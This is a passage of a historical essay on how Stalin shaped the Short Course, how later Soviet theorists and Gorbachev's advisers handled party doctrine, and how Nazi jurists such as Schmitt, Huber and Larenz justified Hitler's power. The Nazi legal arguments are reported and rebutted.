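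Stalin did not read the new version seriously until late February or early March 1938. By then he was about to try Nikolai Bukharin, who had been the party's leading theorist in the 1920s. Bukharin and his fellow defendants confessed to belonging to a vast conspiracy, which made the new version out of date. Stalin told Pospelov and Andrei Zhdanov, his chief adviser on propaganda, how the historians would have to change it, and they produced two more drafts by the end of April. The police arrested Stetskii that month and later shot both him and Knorin.

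In the last of these drafts, Yaroslavsky and Pospelov traced the conspiracy back to the party's earliest days. They claimed that its members had tried to kill Lenin and stop the revolution, and had later sabotaged industry and the collective farms in league with Germany, Poland and Japan.

The historians did not decide the conclusion, and they had trouble even finding out what it was. Stalin chose the themes and his police supplied the facts, which changed with each trial. Writing what Stalin wanted did not guarantee a historian's survival. Nothing suggests that the police arrested Knorin or Stetskii for anything in the drafts, and Brandenberger and Zelenov treat Knorin's arrest as part of a wider purge of the party's ideological staff. Yaroslavsky survived, although Stalin had criticized him in print and he had argued with his superiors.

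### What Stalin changed

Zhdanov seems to have expected the April draft to need little more than proofreading. But Stalin took a dislike to it in May and spent the summer revising it. His changes affected about 40 per cent of the book, according to *Stalin's Master Narrative* (Brandenberger and Zelenov 2019), an edition that marks his insertions and deletions. He told his colleagues that the historians had recited facts and neglected theory. He added a section on Marxist philosophy and organized the story around "socialism in one country", the claim that the Soviet Union could build socialism without waiting for revolutions elsewhere.

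Stalin also scaled back much of the conspiracy in the *Short Course*. Brandenberger and Zelenov explain in *Stalin's Catechism* (2019), an interview about their edition, that he denied that Bukharin had any direct influence over the kulaks, the better-off peasants whose land the state had seized. He also played down the plotters' contacts with foreign governments and wrote that the purges had stopped any terrorist plans already in motion. Yet he had himself approved the struggle against internal enemies as a theme in 1937 (Brandenberger 2020, *Stalin as historian*).

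Brandenberger thinks the cuts show that Stalin was having second thoughts about the terror. This may be right, since the terror officially ended that November. But a ruler about to end a campaign also has reason to announce that it succeeded, whether or not he regrets it. And Stalin did not withdraw the charges. The published *History of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union (Bolsheviks)* still contained a passage on agents of the German and Japanese fascists, and its readers learned that the lesson of the trials was to be more vigilant.

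Stalin's other deletions are more surprising because they reduced his own role in the book. Yaroslavsky and Pospelov had credited him with almost everything important the party had done since Lenin's death in 1924. Stalin reassigned much of the credit to Lenin or to the central party apparatus, and removed so much about himself that Pospelov wrote to him in August to protest. Pospelov may have believed the book needed the praise, or he may have thought it unsafe to accept the cuts without objecting. Brandenberger argues that Stalin regarded his personality cult as a concession to uneducated people and thought party members could do without most of it.

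Stalin cut other people's roles much more severely than his own. He played down or deleted what workers, soldiers, peasants, women and non-Russians had done in 1917, so that the revolution became the work of the Bolshevik leadership. Nurejev (2008), in *Sovjetunionens kommunistiska partis historia, kortfattad kurs*, an article based on transcripts of the Politburo's discussion of the *Short Course*, adds that he removed the other old Bolsheviks and left Marx, Engels, Lenin and himself as the only authorities. Since the other three were dead, the book contained nobody who might rival him, and he could safely be modest about his own deeds.

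Yaroslavsky and Pospelov thus supplied most of the narrative, but Stalin supplied the general principles, which rulers usually leave to their theorists. One of these, stated in the conclusion, was that Marxism is a science and that Marxists must replace old formulas with new ones as conditions change. *Stalin Versus Stalinism*, a review of the 2019 edition, concludes from this that Stalin was "a militant critic of dogmatism". But in both of his examples Lenin had corrected Marx or his followers, by preferring soviets (workers' councils) to a parliament and by holding that socialism could succeed in one country. When an ordinary historian tried to correct the party's view of Lenin, Stalin called it slander.

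### One book for every official

*Pravda*, the party newspaper, published the Short Course in September 1938. On 11 and 12 October the Politburo met solely to discuss how to teach it, with nineteen regional party officials as guests. Formal Politburo meetings had become rare during the terror.

Stalin told the meeting that he meant the book above all for officials, the people who ran the state and worked with their minds. In the transcripts that Nurejev used, he then estimated that Bukharin had had between ten and thirty thousand followers, perhaps more, and Trotsky at least as many. He admitted that not all of them had been spies, which was hard to square with the trials. Many, he said, were officials who could not accept the sudden turn to collective farming because they did not understand the laws of political development. Nurejev takes him to have meant that an earlier Short Course would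 have made the mass purges unnecessary. If so, Stalin was blaming the purges on poor education.

The teaching was poor too. Troshin, who ran propaganda in the Gorky region, reported that half-literate instructors were teaching engineers who knew more Marxist theory than they did, and that lecturers had already padded the first chapter with their own material. Zhdanov told the meeting that one instructor had taught his class that the Boxer Rebellion got its name from boxing.

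On 14 November the Central Committee resolved to base all party education on the Short Course, and libraries and reading rooms throughout the country withdrew competing texts. Soviet citizens had to read it until 1956, and the state printed more than forty million copies. Schoolbooks, films and museum displays followed its account. After the war, communist governments in Eastern Europe and China used it as a guide to building socialism. But Brandenberger doubts that it was very effective for indoctrination, because Stalin had cut the people out of the story and left it "anonymous, schematic and bloodless".

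### Why nobody updated it

The narrative stopped in 1937, and parts of it soon looked wrong. Yaroslavsky and Pospelov had warned of an imminent war against the Soviet Union. Stalin reversed the argument, writing that a new imperialist war had already begun, but that it was between capitalist powers and did not immediately threaten his own country. Germany's invasion in June 1941 undermined this claim.

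By 1944, propaganda officials were asking for new work on party history. Between 1945 and 1949 the Marx-Engels-Lenin Institute, which looked after the party's canonical texts, twice drafted chapters to extend the Short Course to the end of the war. Stalin seems to have also considered revising the older chapters, but he shelved all of it.

No document explains why. Brandenberger and Zelenov suggest that Stalin lacked the time, that other ideological projects distracted him, or that he could not connect the book's argument with the postwar world. The last explanation has the best support, because the institute kept struggling with the same problem for three years after his death. Stalin had built the book around socialism in one country, but by the end of 1949 communist parties governed from East Berlin to Beijing.

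If this explanation is right, Stalin had produced a doctrine that he himself found hard to change, even though nobody could have stopped him. In 1938 he had thrown out themes he had chosen himself in a single summer, when the book was still a manuscript that few people had seen. Ten years later every official had studied it, and each change would have raised the question of what else the party had got wrong.

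The Short Course restricted what Stalin could say about the past much more than what he could do. He signed a pact with Hitler in August 1939 and dissolved the Comintern, the international organization of communist parties, in 1943, without changing the book to account for either. His historians also did not improve his aims while they were writing it. The clearest objection any of them raised to his revisions came from Pospelov, who wanted him to keep more of the praise.

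After the war, Stalin intervened in disputes in several sciences. In 1948 he backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics and believed that plants pass on characteristics they acquire from their surroundings. Stalin edited Lysenko's main speech, and where Lysenko had claimed that all science has a class character, he wrote a mocking note in the margin asking about mathematics. But he let the attack on genetics stand, and universities dismissed geneticists and stopped teaching their subject. In 1950 he intervened in linguistics, where followers of Nikolai Marr had imposed a theory that languages belong to classes. Stalin rejected the theory in *Pravda*, adding that no science can flourish without open criticism, and linguists promptly adopted his article as the new orthodoxy. In 1952 he told the economists who were writing an official textbook that economic laws apply under socialism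 too, and that planners cannot abolish them. He was closer to the truth about class and language, and about the limits of planning, than many of the theorists he corrected. But Soviet scholars had to wait for him to notice such errors, and he never reversed his support for the attack on genetics.

Yaroslavsky died in 1943, still in favour. Pospelov edited *Pravda* for most of the 1940s and then ran the Marx-Engels-Lenin Institute. In 1956 he helped write the speech in which Nikita Khrushchev, who had succeeded Stalin, denounced him and accused him of using the Short Course to glorify himself. Pospelov was one of the few people who knew how much of the glorification Stalin had cut, and he had asked Stalin to keep it.

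## Soviet theorists after Stalin: guarding the doctrine and changing it

At the Twentieth Party Congress in February 1956, Khrushchev told party members to stop relying on the Short Course, and on the last day, behind closed doors, he denounced Stalin. The party's theorists then had the awkward job of explaining that Stalin had been badly wrong without suggesting that the party had been. They had less to fear than historians had under Stalin, because a theorist who fell out of favour might lose his post or party membership but no longer had to expect being shot.

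### Communism by 1980

Khrushchev wanted a new Party Programme, the document in which the leadership set out its long-term aims, to replace the one from 1919. In *Building communism by numbers*, Fokin, Pivovarov and Brandenberger describe two earlier attempts to replace it under Stalin. In 1938 the Comintern official Dmitry Manuilsky included Friedrich Engels's prediction that the state would wither away under communism in his draft, and Stalin wrote "Ha-ha-ha" in the margin. Zhdanov supervised another set of drafts in 1947, but he died the next year and the work lapsed.

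Drafting of the party Programme resumed in 1958. Boris Ponomarev, who ran the party's relations with communists in capitalist countries, took about a hundred economists, philosophers and statisticians to a sanatorium outside Moscow. He also edited the party history that replaced the Short Course. Otto Kuusinen, a Finnish communist in his late seventies, was editing a new textbook of Marxist philosophy and also had considerable influence on the Programme. According to *Drafting the Third Party Programme* (Sandle, 2005), Kuusinen disliked the staff the propaganda department assigned him and found his own. His recruits included Georgy Arbatov, whom he had noticed at a magazine, and Fyodor Burlatsky, a young party official. Burlatsky remembered that the textbook team and the more conservative history team often ate in the same dining hall and exchanged "caustic remarks".

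Kuusinen's team got one large idea into the Programme, that the Soviet state had become an "all-people's state". Lenin had defined it as a dictatorship of the proletariat, through which the workers suppress other classes. Burlatsky argued for the new definition at Kuusinen's prompting, and the two of them had to fight the ideological officials to get it accepted. A state that represents everybody has no class enemies to suppress, so the idea contradicted Stalin's justification for the purges, which was that such enemies resisted harder as socialism advanced. Khrushchev had rejected Stalin's claim in 1956, so the theorists were extending a position he already held.

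The working group tried unsuccessfully to change Khrushchev's mind about numbers. Aleksandr Zasyadko, whose agency had drawn up economic forecasts to 1980, brought the group figures for the growth of the Soviet and American economies. Burlatsky recalled that the whole group opposed using them because the estimates were "taken out of thin air". Zasyadko ended the discussion by opening his typescript and pointing to an instruction to include the figures, signed by Khrushchev. In April 1961 Khrushchev dictated forty-six pages of changes to the full draft. He warned against promises "we will not be able to keep", but insisted on claiming that the Soviet Union would overtake the United States in output per head by 1970.

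In the final text, the party promised to build communism "in the main" by 1980. It would end the housing shortage by then, and by 1970 Soviet citizens would be eating more meat and dairy products than Americans ate in 1961. In a background document, planners had projected that the average person's yearly consumption of meat would rise from 32 kilograms in 1958 to 85 by 1975, and of fruit from 10 kilograms to 106 by 1980. The CIA's *Economic Implications of Khrushchev's Speech on the Party Program* doubted that Soviet industry would change direction enough to produce all this, and thought that consumers' share of total output would fall.

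The leadership published the draft on 30 July 1961 and invited the whole country to discuss it. Newspaper editors reported that almost 44 million people had attended meetings, while Khrushchev put the number taking part at 82 million. Citizens sent in more than 800 proposals on the theoretical part of the Programme, but the drafters included none of them. Party officials had much more success. Khrushchev wanted a rule that would force them to give up their posts at regular intervals, and they protested so strongly that the drafters went through at least ten versions and ended up with a rule that looked nothing like his proposal.

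Because the Programme set dates for its promises, everyone could see if it failed to meet them. As growth slowed in the 1970s, the authorities withdrew the text from circulation so that people could not compare it with their own lives. Fokin and his colleagues argue that the figures still constrained later reformers, because no leader could retreat from them without admitting failure. This is plausible, but they do not identify a leader who gave up a reform because of the Programme. Khrushchev raised food prices sharply in 1962, only months after promising plenty, and the army put down the resulting uprising in Novocherkassk with gunfire. His successors held down the prices of basic foods for decades, and fear of another uprising probably explains that better than the Programme does.

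### Suslov and the party's claim to know

Mikhail Suslov, the Central Committee secretary responsible for ideology, disagreed with Khrushchev about what party members needed to learn. *After the Kratkii Kurs* (Harris 1984) reconstructs the quarrel from their speeches and party journals. Khrushchev wanted members to study economics and technology, and complained that propagandists made "resounding speeches on the significance of Marxism-Leninism" when they should have been helping to raise production. He held that theory grows out of practice, and his supporters presented his own reforms as contributions to it. Suslov replied that theory develops by staying faithful to its principles, and he never joined in the attacks on the Short Course.

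In 1958 Khrushchev decided to sell the state's tractors and other farm machinery to the collective farms. His allies called this "creative Marxism-Leninism", while Suslov implied that it had no theoretical significance. Pospelov, who had worked on the Short Course for Stalin, criticized Suslov, saying he had failed to see how much the sale had added to Marxist teaching.

But Suslov had a point, because if running the country required only economic knowledge, a party member had no better claim to rule than any competent engineer. In January 1960 the leadership opened the party's courses to people outside it, and millions enrolled. After Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in October 1964, they sharply reduced the number of outsiders in the courses and again told members to "master Marxism-Leninism". Public statements are poor evidence of motive, and Suslov may have been defending his department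 as much as the doctrine. But Khrushchev's successors evidently thought the party needed its members to know something that outsiders did not.

Khrushchev found ideology tedious. Georgy Smirnov, an official in the propaganda department, recalled in his memoirs that in 1964 his department wrote Khrushchev a long speech on the subject. Khrushchev read it out dutifully, wiped his brow and said, "Now let's get down to business!" *The 'Creative Bureaucrat'* (Humphrey, 2008) uses Smirnov's memoirs to study how such officials worked.

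Suslov remained the party's chief ideologist until he died in 1982. The historian Roy Medvedev, writing in New Left Review, listed the press, censorship, publishing, cinema, broadcasting and school textbooks among Suslov's responsibilities. Nobody could get a degree, even in physics, without passing an examination in Marxist philosophy. Suslov also organized the leaders' birthday celebrations, with flattery so crude that, according to Medvedev, intelligent people wondered whether he was trying to undermine the leaders.

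Suslov corrected documents down to the punctuation. When Burlatsky and other consultants, the Central Committee's in-house experts, wrote "Marxism-Leninism and proletarian internationalism", he replaced "and" with a dash every time because he considered them the same thing. The consultants found this very funny. But "proletarian internationalism" meant in practice that foreign communists should follow Moscow, so treating the two as identical implied that nobody could be a Marxist-Leninist without following Moscow.

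### Developed socialism

The theorists still had to deal with the 1980 deadline for reaching communism. They redescribed the present rather than announce that communism would be late. In December 1966 Burlatsky wrote in *Pravda* about building a "developed socialist society", and the following year Leonid Brezhnev, Khrushchev's successor, declared that the Soviet people had built one. Other theorists turned this into a doctrine. They described developed socialism as a long historical stage that a country had to pass through before it could reach communism, and they set no date for its end. On this account the country was at the stage where it should be, so the party had not missed a deadline.

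The new stage was a rationalization, since nobody would have needed it if the forecasts had come true. It was also more realistic than Khrushchev's promise, and it let officials stop pretending that communism was near. But citizens lost the one test of the party's knowledge that they could apply themselves, because they could count the kilograms of meat they ate in a year but had no way to check whether socialism was developed.

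The theory left room for argument about how far the country had come. In 1983 Yuri Andropov, who had succeeded Brezhnev, published an article on Marx and socialist construction. Smirnov understood it to mean that Brezhnev had been wrong to claim that the country had achieved developed socialism, and that the Soviet system of government could not cope with an educated society. The prose was so heavy that a casual reader could easily have missed the point, but Smirnov found the article a "breath of fresh air".

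### Repeating the words exactly

Most Soviet citizens no longer read such prose for its meaning. The anthropologist Alexei Yurchak explained why in his 2006 book *Everything Was Forever, Until It Was No More*. Stalin could stand above the doctrine and correct it, as he had done in linguistics. After his death nobody had that authority, so officials protected themselves by repeating the phrases of earlier texts as exactly as they could. Yurchak pointed out that a person who votes for a resolution both states an opinion and performs an act with consequences under the rules. In his account, the act came to matter far more than the opinion. Members of the Komsomol, the party's youth league, raised their hands for resolutions they had not listened to, which left them free to get on with work and friendships they cared about.

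Yurchak does not think that these people were simply pretending. Yurchak (2023) says in *The present moral catastrophe, the USSR, and Putin* that the state did not even expect everyone to believe they would live under communism, but that many doctors, teachers and engineers shared socialist values and thought their work important. The historian Sheila Fitzpatrick, reviewing his book *Everything Was For Ever, Until It Was No More* in the London Review of Books, picked out a provincial Komsomol organiser named Igor, who despised the organisation's "tedious formalism" but felt personally committed to its concern for the common good.

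Fitzpatrick doubted that changes in language alone could have brought down a state. Yurchak answered that he had tried to explain why nobody expected the collapse, not what caused it. Platt and Nathans (2011), in *Socialist in Form, Indeterminate in Content*, find this answer too modest, because the conditions that made collapse possible must be part of its explanation.

Humphrey instead objects that Yurchak looked mainly at young people in the big cities. Inside the Central Committee, she argues, officials fought over the content of texts because they thought it would affect policy. In 1972 Anatoly Chernyaev, an official in the International Department, wrote a passage for a Brezhnev speech that defined the working class as more than manual labourers. Someone hostile to him found the same definition in the work of a French "revisionist", the department split into two camps, and Chernyaev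 nearly lost his party membership. He later admitted that the definition was a trifle and that he had held out mainly from pride, but his enemies plainly took the words seriously.

Yurchak and Humphrey may both be right, since they studied different audiences. The students who voted without listening dealt with the same doctrine as the officials who searched each other's drafts for heresies, but only the officials could get into trouble over a definition.

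### The reformers inside the apparatus

Chernyaev belonged to a loose group of officials and scholars who are the best evidence that theorists can do more than entrench a ruler's values. Several, including Arbatov, Chernyaev and Georgy Shakhnazarov, had worked in Prague on *Problems of Peace and Socialism*, an international communist journal founded in 1958. In 1961 Andropov, a protégé of Kuusinen, was handling relations with other communist governments and set up a group of consultants under Burlatsky. Economists and foreign-policy specialists found similar shelter in new research institutes, including one in Siberia, far from party supervisors in Moscow. Sandle describes these places as a space between "unthinking conformity and open dissent".

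Propaganda officials had quite radical ideas early on. In 1962 two of them, Smirnov and Alexander Yakovlev, helped draft a new constitution for Khrushchev. They proposed fixed terms for political office, elected factory directors, public access to the work of government bodies, and a citizen's right to take officials to court. The draft was ready by early 1963, but the leadership would not accept it. After Khrushchev's fall, Smirnov asked whether work on it would continue, and his boss dismissed the question as childish.

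For the next twenty years they had little effect on what Soviet leaders wanted. A photograph in the National Security Archive shows Chernyaev with Brezhnev and other speechwriters at a state dacha in the mid-1970s. Kitaeva, in a thesis on the general secretaries' speechwriters, concludes that under Brezhnev their collective writing became a routine way of passing on party directives. Andropov had known the consultants longer and liked their company, but from 1967 he ran the KGB and directed the persecution of dissidents.

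Mikhail Gorbachev became general secretary in March 1985. At first he mostly wanted faster growth, better discipline and less drinking. By 1988 he was planning contested elections, and in early 1990 he gave up the party's constitutional monopoly on power. By then Yakovlev was his closest ally in the leadership, Chernyaev and Shakhnazarov were on his personal staff, and Arbatov had been advising him on the United States.

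### Persuasion, economic failure or selection

Economic failure only partly explains the change in Gorbachev's aims. It can explain why he wanted to change something, but not why he chose elections. Growth had been slowing for years, and he was certainly worried about it. But Brezhnev had also seen slow growth and done little, and Andropov had sent police to look for people who were skipping work. Yegor Ligachev, for a time Gorbachev's second-in-command, knew the same figures and resisted much of the political reform. China's leaders freed large parts of their economy but kept the party's monopoly on power.

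Alternatively, Gorbachev may already have held these views and appointed people who shared them. Humphrey's account of Smirnov supports this. Within two days of taking power, Gorbachev invited Smirnov to become an assistant, and she thinks he must have done so because he knew Smirnov's opinions. Smirnov burst out, "We must save socialism!" and Gorbachev replied, "We must save Russia!" Smirnov then opposed Yakovlev over multi-party democracy and private property, and Gorbachev moved him out to run the Institute of Marxism-Leninism. Smirnov wrote after losing this dispute, and may have read into Gorbachev's reply a meaning that it acquired only later. Still, if a leader drops the advisers who disagree with him, those who remain will seem to have persuaded him, even if he already shared their views.

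But selection does not easily explain why Gorbachev's aims kept changing after he had chosen his advisers. In December 1985 Yakovlev sent him a memorandum proposing contested elections and splitting the Communist Party into two competing parties. By Yakovlev's account, Gorbachev answered that it was too early. He may have agreed and been waiting, or he may have been politely refusing. He adopted contested elections within three years but never tried the two-party plan.

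The evidence of persuasion is clearer in arms control. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Gorbachev refused to make any deal on nuclear missiles unless the Americans also limited their missile-defence programme. In February 1987 Yakovlev advised him in writing to negotiate separately on medium-range missiles, and within days Gorbachev did so. Yakovlev cannot take all the credit, because others, including the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov, were urging the same step. The cost of the arms race also gave Gorbachev a reason to listen.

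The most likely explanation combines all three. Economic trouble made Gorbachev look for new ideas, he chose advisers whose ideas already appealed to him, and they then led him further than he had meant to go. It is hard to tell how much further, because most of the evidence comes from the advisers' memoirs, and they had good reason to exaggerate their influence.

### What the advisers needed

The reformers could advise Gorbachev only because they had survived their earlier defeats. In 1972 Yakovlev attacked Russian nationalism in print, and the leadership sent him to Canada as ambassador for ten years. When Smirnov's ideas lost out under Brezhnev, he went into academic work. Stalin's police had shot men like Stetskii, so a new leader in 1939 would have struggled to find anyone who could offer different advice on doctrine.

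Advisers also needed to know things that the official doctrine left out, and the party made these hard to learn even for its own propagandists. Smirnov's department sent him around the country to lecture on current events, using news-agency reports that he could not take into another room. Once, in Turkmenistan, he was about to speak on international relations when his superiors telephoned urgently to tell him that the leadership had just dismissed Marshal Zhukov, the country's most famous soldier. After another trip he reported mass theft of state property, and nobody replied. Yakovlev, by contrast, spent a decade watching how another country worked, and then ran one of the Moscow institutes. Smirnov apparently never travelled outside the socialist countries, which may help explain why he found it harder than Yakovlev to imagine giving up the party's leading role.

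They also needed a ruler who wanted their advice, which they could not arrange for themselves. Gorbachev asked Smirnov, "What should a General Secretary do now?" It is difficult to imagine Brezhnev asking that. Gorbachev was also willing to alter the doctrine when it got in his way. In Smirnov's draft of a report on social policy, Gorbachev crossed out a quotation from Marx that allowed individuals to own only goods for personal use, suggesting that everyone already knew it. Smirnov later decided that he had watched Gorbachev remove a theoretical obstacle to privatization.

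Gorbachev could not discard everything he had learned as a party official, though. Soviet theorists had taught for decades that national differences would fade under socialism, and neither he nor his advisers were prepared for how strongly people still felt about them. In January 1990, two months before Lithuania declared independence, he visited Vilnius, the capital of the Soviet republic, where a worker raised the subject of independence. Gorbachev told the man that some professor must have put him up to it, adding, "I know the working class well."

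## Nazi jurists and the theory of the Führer state

The lawyers who wanted to write official doctrine for Hitler had only the 1920 party programme, Hitler's book and his speeches to work with, whereas Soviet theorists could quote Marx and Lenin, even against a general secretary. Hans Frank, the party's leading lawyer, founded an Academy for German Law in June 1933 to work out what National Socialist law should be. Its committee on legal philosophy first met in May 1934, at the Nietzsche Archive in Weimar, and the deputy chairman then asked the members to explain in writing how the idea of "German" was connected with law. According to Pauer-Studer (2021), in *Die Politisierung des Rechts im Nationalsozialismus*, the replies mostly repeated familiar phrases about the unity of the people. One professor answered that the question needed so much preparatory work that it called for a research institute.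 Carl Schmitt and the philosopher Martin Heidegger both sat on the committee, but its file contains no answer from either.

Hitler had some use for lawyers because he had come to power by largely legal means. President Hindenburg appointed him chancellor in January 1933. In February, after the Reichstag fire, Hindenburg signed a decree suspending civil liberties, and in March the Reichstag passed the Enabling Act, which let the cabinet make laws that departed from the constitution. The regime could therefore claim what Weber called legality, and judges and civil servants could keep obeying with a clear conscience. But a ruler who relies on the law invites people to ask whether he obeys it, so the jurists had to explain how Hitler could rule through the law without being subject to it.

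### Schmitt's defence of the June killings

Before 1933 Schmitt was one of Germany's best-known constitutional lawyers and a harsh critic of party politics, but not a Nazi. *The Expendable Kronjurist* (Bendersky 1979) shows that he had advised the circle around General Kurt von Schleicher, the last chancellor before Hitler, on how to use the president's emergency powers to keep the Nazis out of power. He changed sides after the Enabling Act and joined the party on 1 May 1933. In July Hermann Göring, who ran Prussia, made him a Prussian State Councillor. On 30 June 1934, during a Nazi purge, a murder squad shot Schleicher and his wife. A month later Schmitt defended the purge in "The Führer Protects Justice", an article in the law journal he edited.

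Hitler's main target had been Ernst Röhm, the head of the stormtroopers, who wanted his men to take over much of the army's role. Hitler told the Reichstag on 13 July that 77 people had died. Vagts (2012), in *Carl Schmitt's Ultimate Emergency*, puts the real number at two or even three times that. In the same speech, Hitler said that "in this hour" he had been responsible for the fate of the nation and had therefore been its supreme judge. Schmitt wrote his article, which Vagts includes in English translation, as a commentary on the speech.

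Schmitt began with the collapse of 1918. In October 1917 the government told the Reichstag that leaders of a naval mutiny had been in touch with deputies of the Independent Socialists. The Reichstag replied indignantly that a party had a constitutional right to spread its views in the army, and that there was no conclusive proof of treason. Schmitt said that the proof came a year later, when the Independent Socialists helped make the revolution. In his view legal scruples had paralysed and destroyed the empire, and Hitler had the right to found a new state because he had taken this lesson seriously. As Vagts points out, the history is wrong, because the army's commanders had failed to defeat the Allies and had themselves asked the government to make peace. Even if it were right, it would support prosecuting mutineers on weaker evidence, not letting Hitler shoot people without a trial. Nobody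 produced evidence that Röhm had been plotting to seize power.

Schmitt's second step was to claim that leadership includes judging. "The real Führer is always a judge", he wrote, and he accused anyone who separated the two roles of using the courts to undermine the state. Hitler had claimed to be the supreme judge for the length of an emergency, but Schmitt made the role permanent by writing "always". He also responded to the criminal lawyer Franz von Liszt, who had called the criminal code the "Magna Carta of the criminal", meaning that the state may punish even a criminal only as the law provides. Schmitt replied that this view turns constitutional law into the Magna Carta of traitors.

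Schmitt then denied that the killings had needed later approval. He rejected the defence a liberal lawyer might have offered, that Hitler broke the law in an emergency and the Reichstag afterwards excused him, because it concedes that there was something to excuse. He called Hitler's action "true judging", which was not subject to the courts because it was itself the highest justice. He reasoned that all law comes from the people's right to life, so a leader who saves the people draws on the same source that gives statutes their force. He also cited an older doctrine, accepted in some liberal states, that courts may not review certain political acts of government. Vagts finds the article ambiguous because Schmitt seems at some points to defend an emergency measure and at others to say that law is irrelevant to the Führer. The older doctrine does conflict with the claim that Hitler was judging,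 since lawyers who keep courts out of political decisions do so because such decisions are not judgments.

Finally, Schmitt argued that killings Hitler had not authorized were crimes, made worse by the purity of Hitler's own justice, and that prosecutors should pursue them with special severity. But he added that in doubtful cases only Hitler and his ministers, not the courts, could decide which killings Hitler had authorized, so this limit protected nobody from them. Bendersky says that Schmitt condoned only the action against the stormtroopers and took exception to the murder of Schleicher. However, the article doesn't mention Schleicher, whom Hitler had accused of treason in the very speech Schmitt was praising, so few readers could have noticed a protest if Schmitt intended one.

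The killers were already protected from prosecution when Schmitt's article appeared. On 3 July the cabinet had issued a one-sentence law declaring that the measures taken from 30 June to 2 July to put down treasonous attacks were lawful as self-defence by the state. The law covered only those three days, and by issuing it the cabinet implied that the killings needed a law to make them legal. Schmitt argued that they were lawful from the moment Hitler ordered them, which meant that no such law was needed and that any other killings Hitler ordered would also be lawful. In April 1942 the Reichstag formally confirmed that Hitler, as supreme judge, could remove judges regardless of existing law. Hitler had claimed that title himself in 1934, so nobody can show that he got the idea from Schmitt. But for eight years, lawyers who wanted to defend the claim had been able to cite Schmitt as an eminent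 authority.

Schmitt may have written out of fear. Bendersky reports that Schmitt was shocked by Schleicher's death, thought he might be next, and believed that Göring had saved him. Vagts replies that by August the murders were over and Schmitt had no reason to expect to be killed. Silence might still have been awkward, because in January a party press office had insisted on an article that Schmitt had tried to decline. But fear would explain only why he defended the killings, not why he chose to go much further than the cabinet, which had called them an emergency measure.

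### Huber, Larenz and the Kiel School

In April 1933 a new law removed Jews and political opponents from the civil service, including the universities. At Kiel the authorities filled the vacant law chairs with young men they expected to renew the subject, and historians call them the Kiel School. Ernst Rudolf Huber, a former student of Schmitt's, replaced the international lawyer Walther Schücking. Karl Larenz, a philosopher of law, took the chair of Gerhart Husserl, who was of Jewish descent.

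Huber produced the fullest theory of Hitler's constitutional position in *Constitutional Law of the Greater German Reich* (1939). Murphy, Stevens and colleagues called it his "basic work" and translated parts of it in *National Socialism*, a US government study of Nazi ideology. Huber argued that a people is a real unity with a history and a mission, not a collection of individuals, and therefore has an objective will that may differ from what its members want. In his theory, the Führer bears that will and may act in its name against the opinions of individual Germans when they turn away from the people's mission.

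The idea of a general will came from Jean-Jacques Rousseau, and Huber had to explain why Rousseau had drawn republican conclusions from it. Huber said that Rousseau's general will was only a compromise between competing interests. Pauer-Studer objects that Rousseau distinguished the general will from the sum of what individuals want, and that the Nazi theorists deliberately ignored this. Rousseau also wanted citizens to make the laws, whereas Huber gave them no part in finding out what their will was.

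The weak point in Huber's theory is the claim that Hitler bore the people's will, which Huber gave no way of checking. On his account, a vote against Hitler would show only that the voters had lost sight of their mission. The Bolsheviks had protected themselves against elections in a similar way, but they appealed to a theory that other people could study. Huber added that the Führer's power was unlimited but not arbitrary, because his duty to the people bound him from within. However, only the Führer could interpret the mission to which he answered. Bossuet had also argued that the absolute power of kings was not arbitrary, but his king expected to answer to God, and a priest could refuse absolution to the king's mistress.

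Larenz applied similar ideas to private law. Under the first section of the German Civil Code, a human being's legal capacity begins at birth, so everyone can own property, make contracts and sue. In a 1935 essay Larenz argued that people have rights through their place in a community, not simply as human beings. He held that the community that makes law is the people, and that only those of German blood belong to it. He proposed to put this principle at the head of the legal order in place of the code's first section. Outsiders would not lose every right, but they would have only as much legal capacity as the people chose to allow its guests.

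Larenz presented himself as a follower of Hegel, who taught that law expresses the ethical life of a people. But Hegel also wrote in the *Philosophy of Right* that a man counts as a man because he is a man, not because he is a Jew, Catholic, Protestant or German. Larenz's conclusion follows from his premise about community only if one adds his premise about blood, which he took from the party, not from Hegel.

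The regime never rewrote the first section of the code, but in June 1936 Germany's highest civil court heard a dispute between a film company and a Jewish director, Erik Charell. Their contract let the company withdraw if illness, death or a similar cause prevented him from doing his work. The judges held that being Jewish now had the same effect, and said that in the National Socialist view only people of German descent had full legal standing. They may have reached this view without reading Larenz, but their ruling shows how his argument could affect a person's rights under a contract.

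### The professors' declaration and Heidegger

Many academics outside the law faculties also publicly supported the regime. On 11 November 1933, the day before a referendum on Germany's withdrawal from the League of Nations, speakers at a rally in Leipzig presented a declaration of allegiance by German professors to Hitler and the National Socialist state. Nearly 900 people signed it by the usual count, although Rockmore, in *On Heidegger's Nazism and Philosophy*, says at least a thousand did. On either count they were a minority, since seven Prussian universities alone had about 2,500 teachers that summer, and the signatories came from universities, technical colleges, teacher-training colleges and seminaries in several parts of the country and included some people who were not professors.

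We cannot tell from the declaration how many of them meant it. More than eleven per cent of Germany's professors lost their chairs in the purges, by Bendersky's figure, and Nazi students disrupted the lectures of those who would not cooperate. But fear of dismissal cannot explain every such statement. Roßberg, in *Statement by Berlin University instructors in support of the Hitler regime*, describes one that Berlin lecturers issued in February 1933, more than a month before the law that forced their Jewish colleagues out of their posts.

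Heidegger, already one of Europe's most famous philosophers, spoke at the Leipzig rally. He had become rector of Freiburg University in April 1933 and joined the party soon afterwards. In his inaugural address he said that the academic freedom celebrated by German universities had been merely negative, a freedom from concern and restraint, and that students would find real freedom in serving the people. That autumn he told students that the Führer alone was the German reality and its law. He seems to have hoped to give the movement a philosophical direction, but party ideologists such as Ernst Krieck attacked his philosophy, and he resigned as rector in April 1934. Hitler gained some prestige from Heidegger's support, but there is no sign that he adopted any of his ideas. Heidegger remained a party member until 1945.

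### Schmitt's fall

Like Heidegger, Schmitt hoped to shape the movement he had joined. In 1933 he proposed a three-part constitution of state, party and people. The party would lead, but he assumed that once Hitler had made the political decisions, the civil service and the army could carry on their traditional work without constant interference. He later told his questioners at Nuremberg, "I wanted to give the word national socialism my own meaning."

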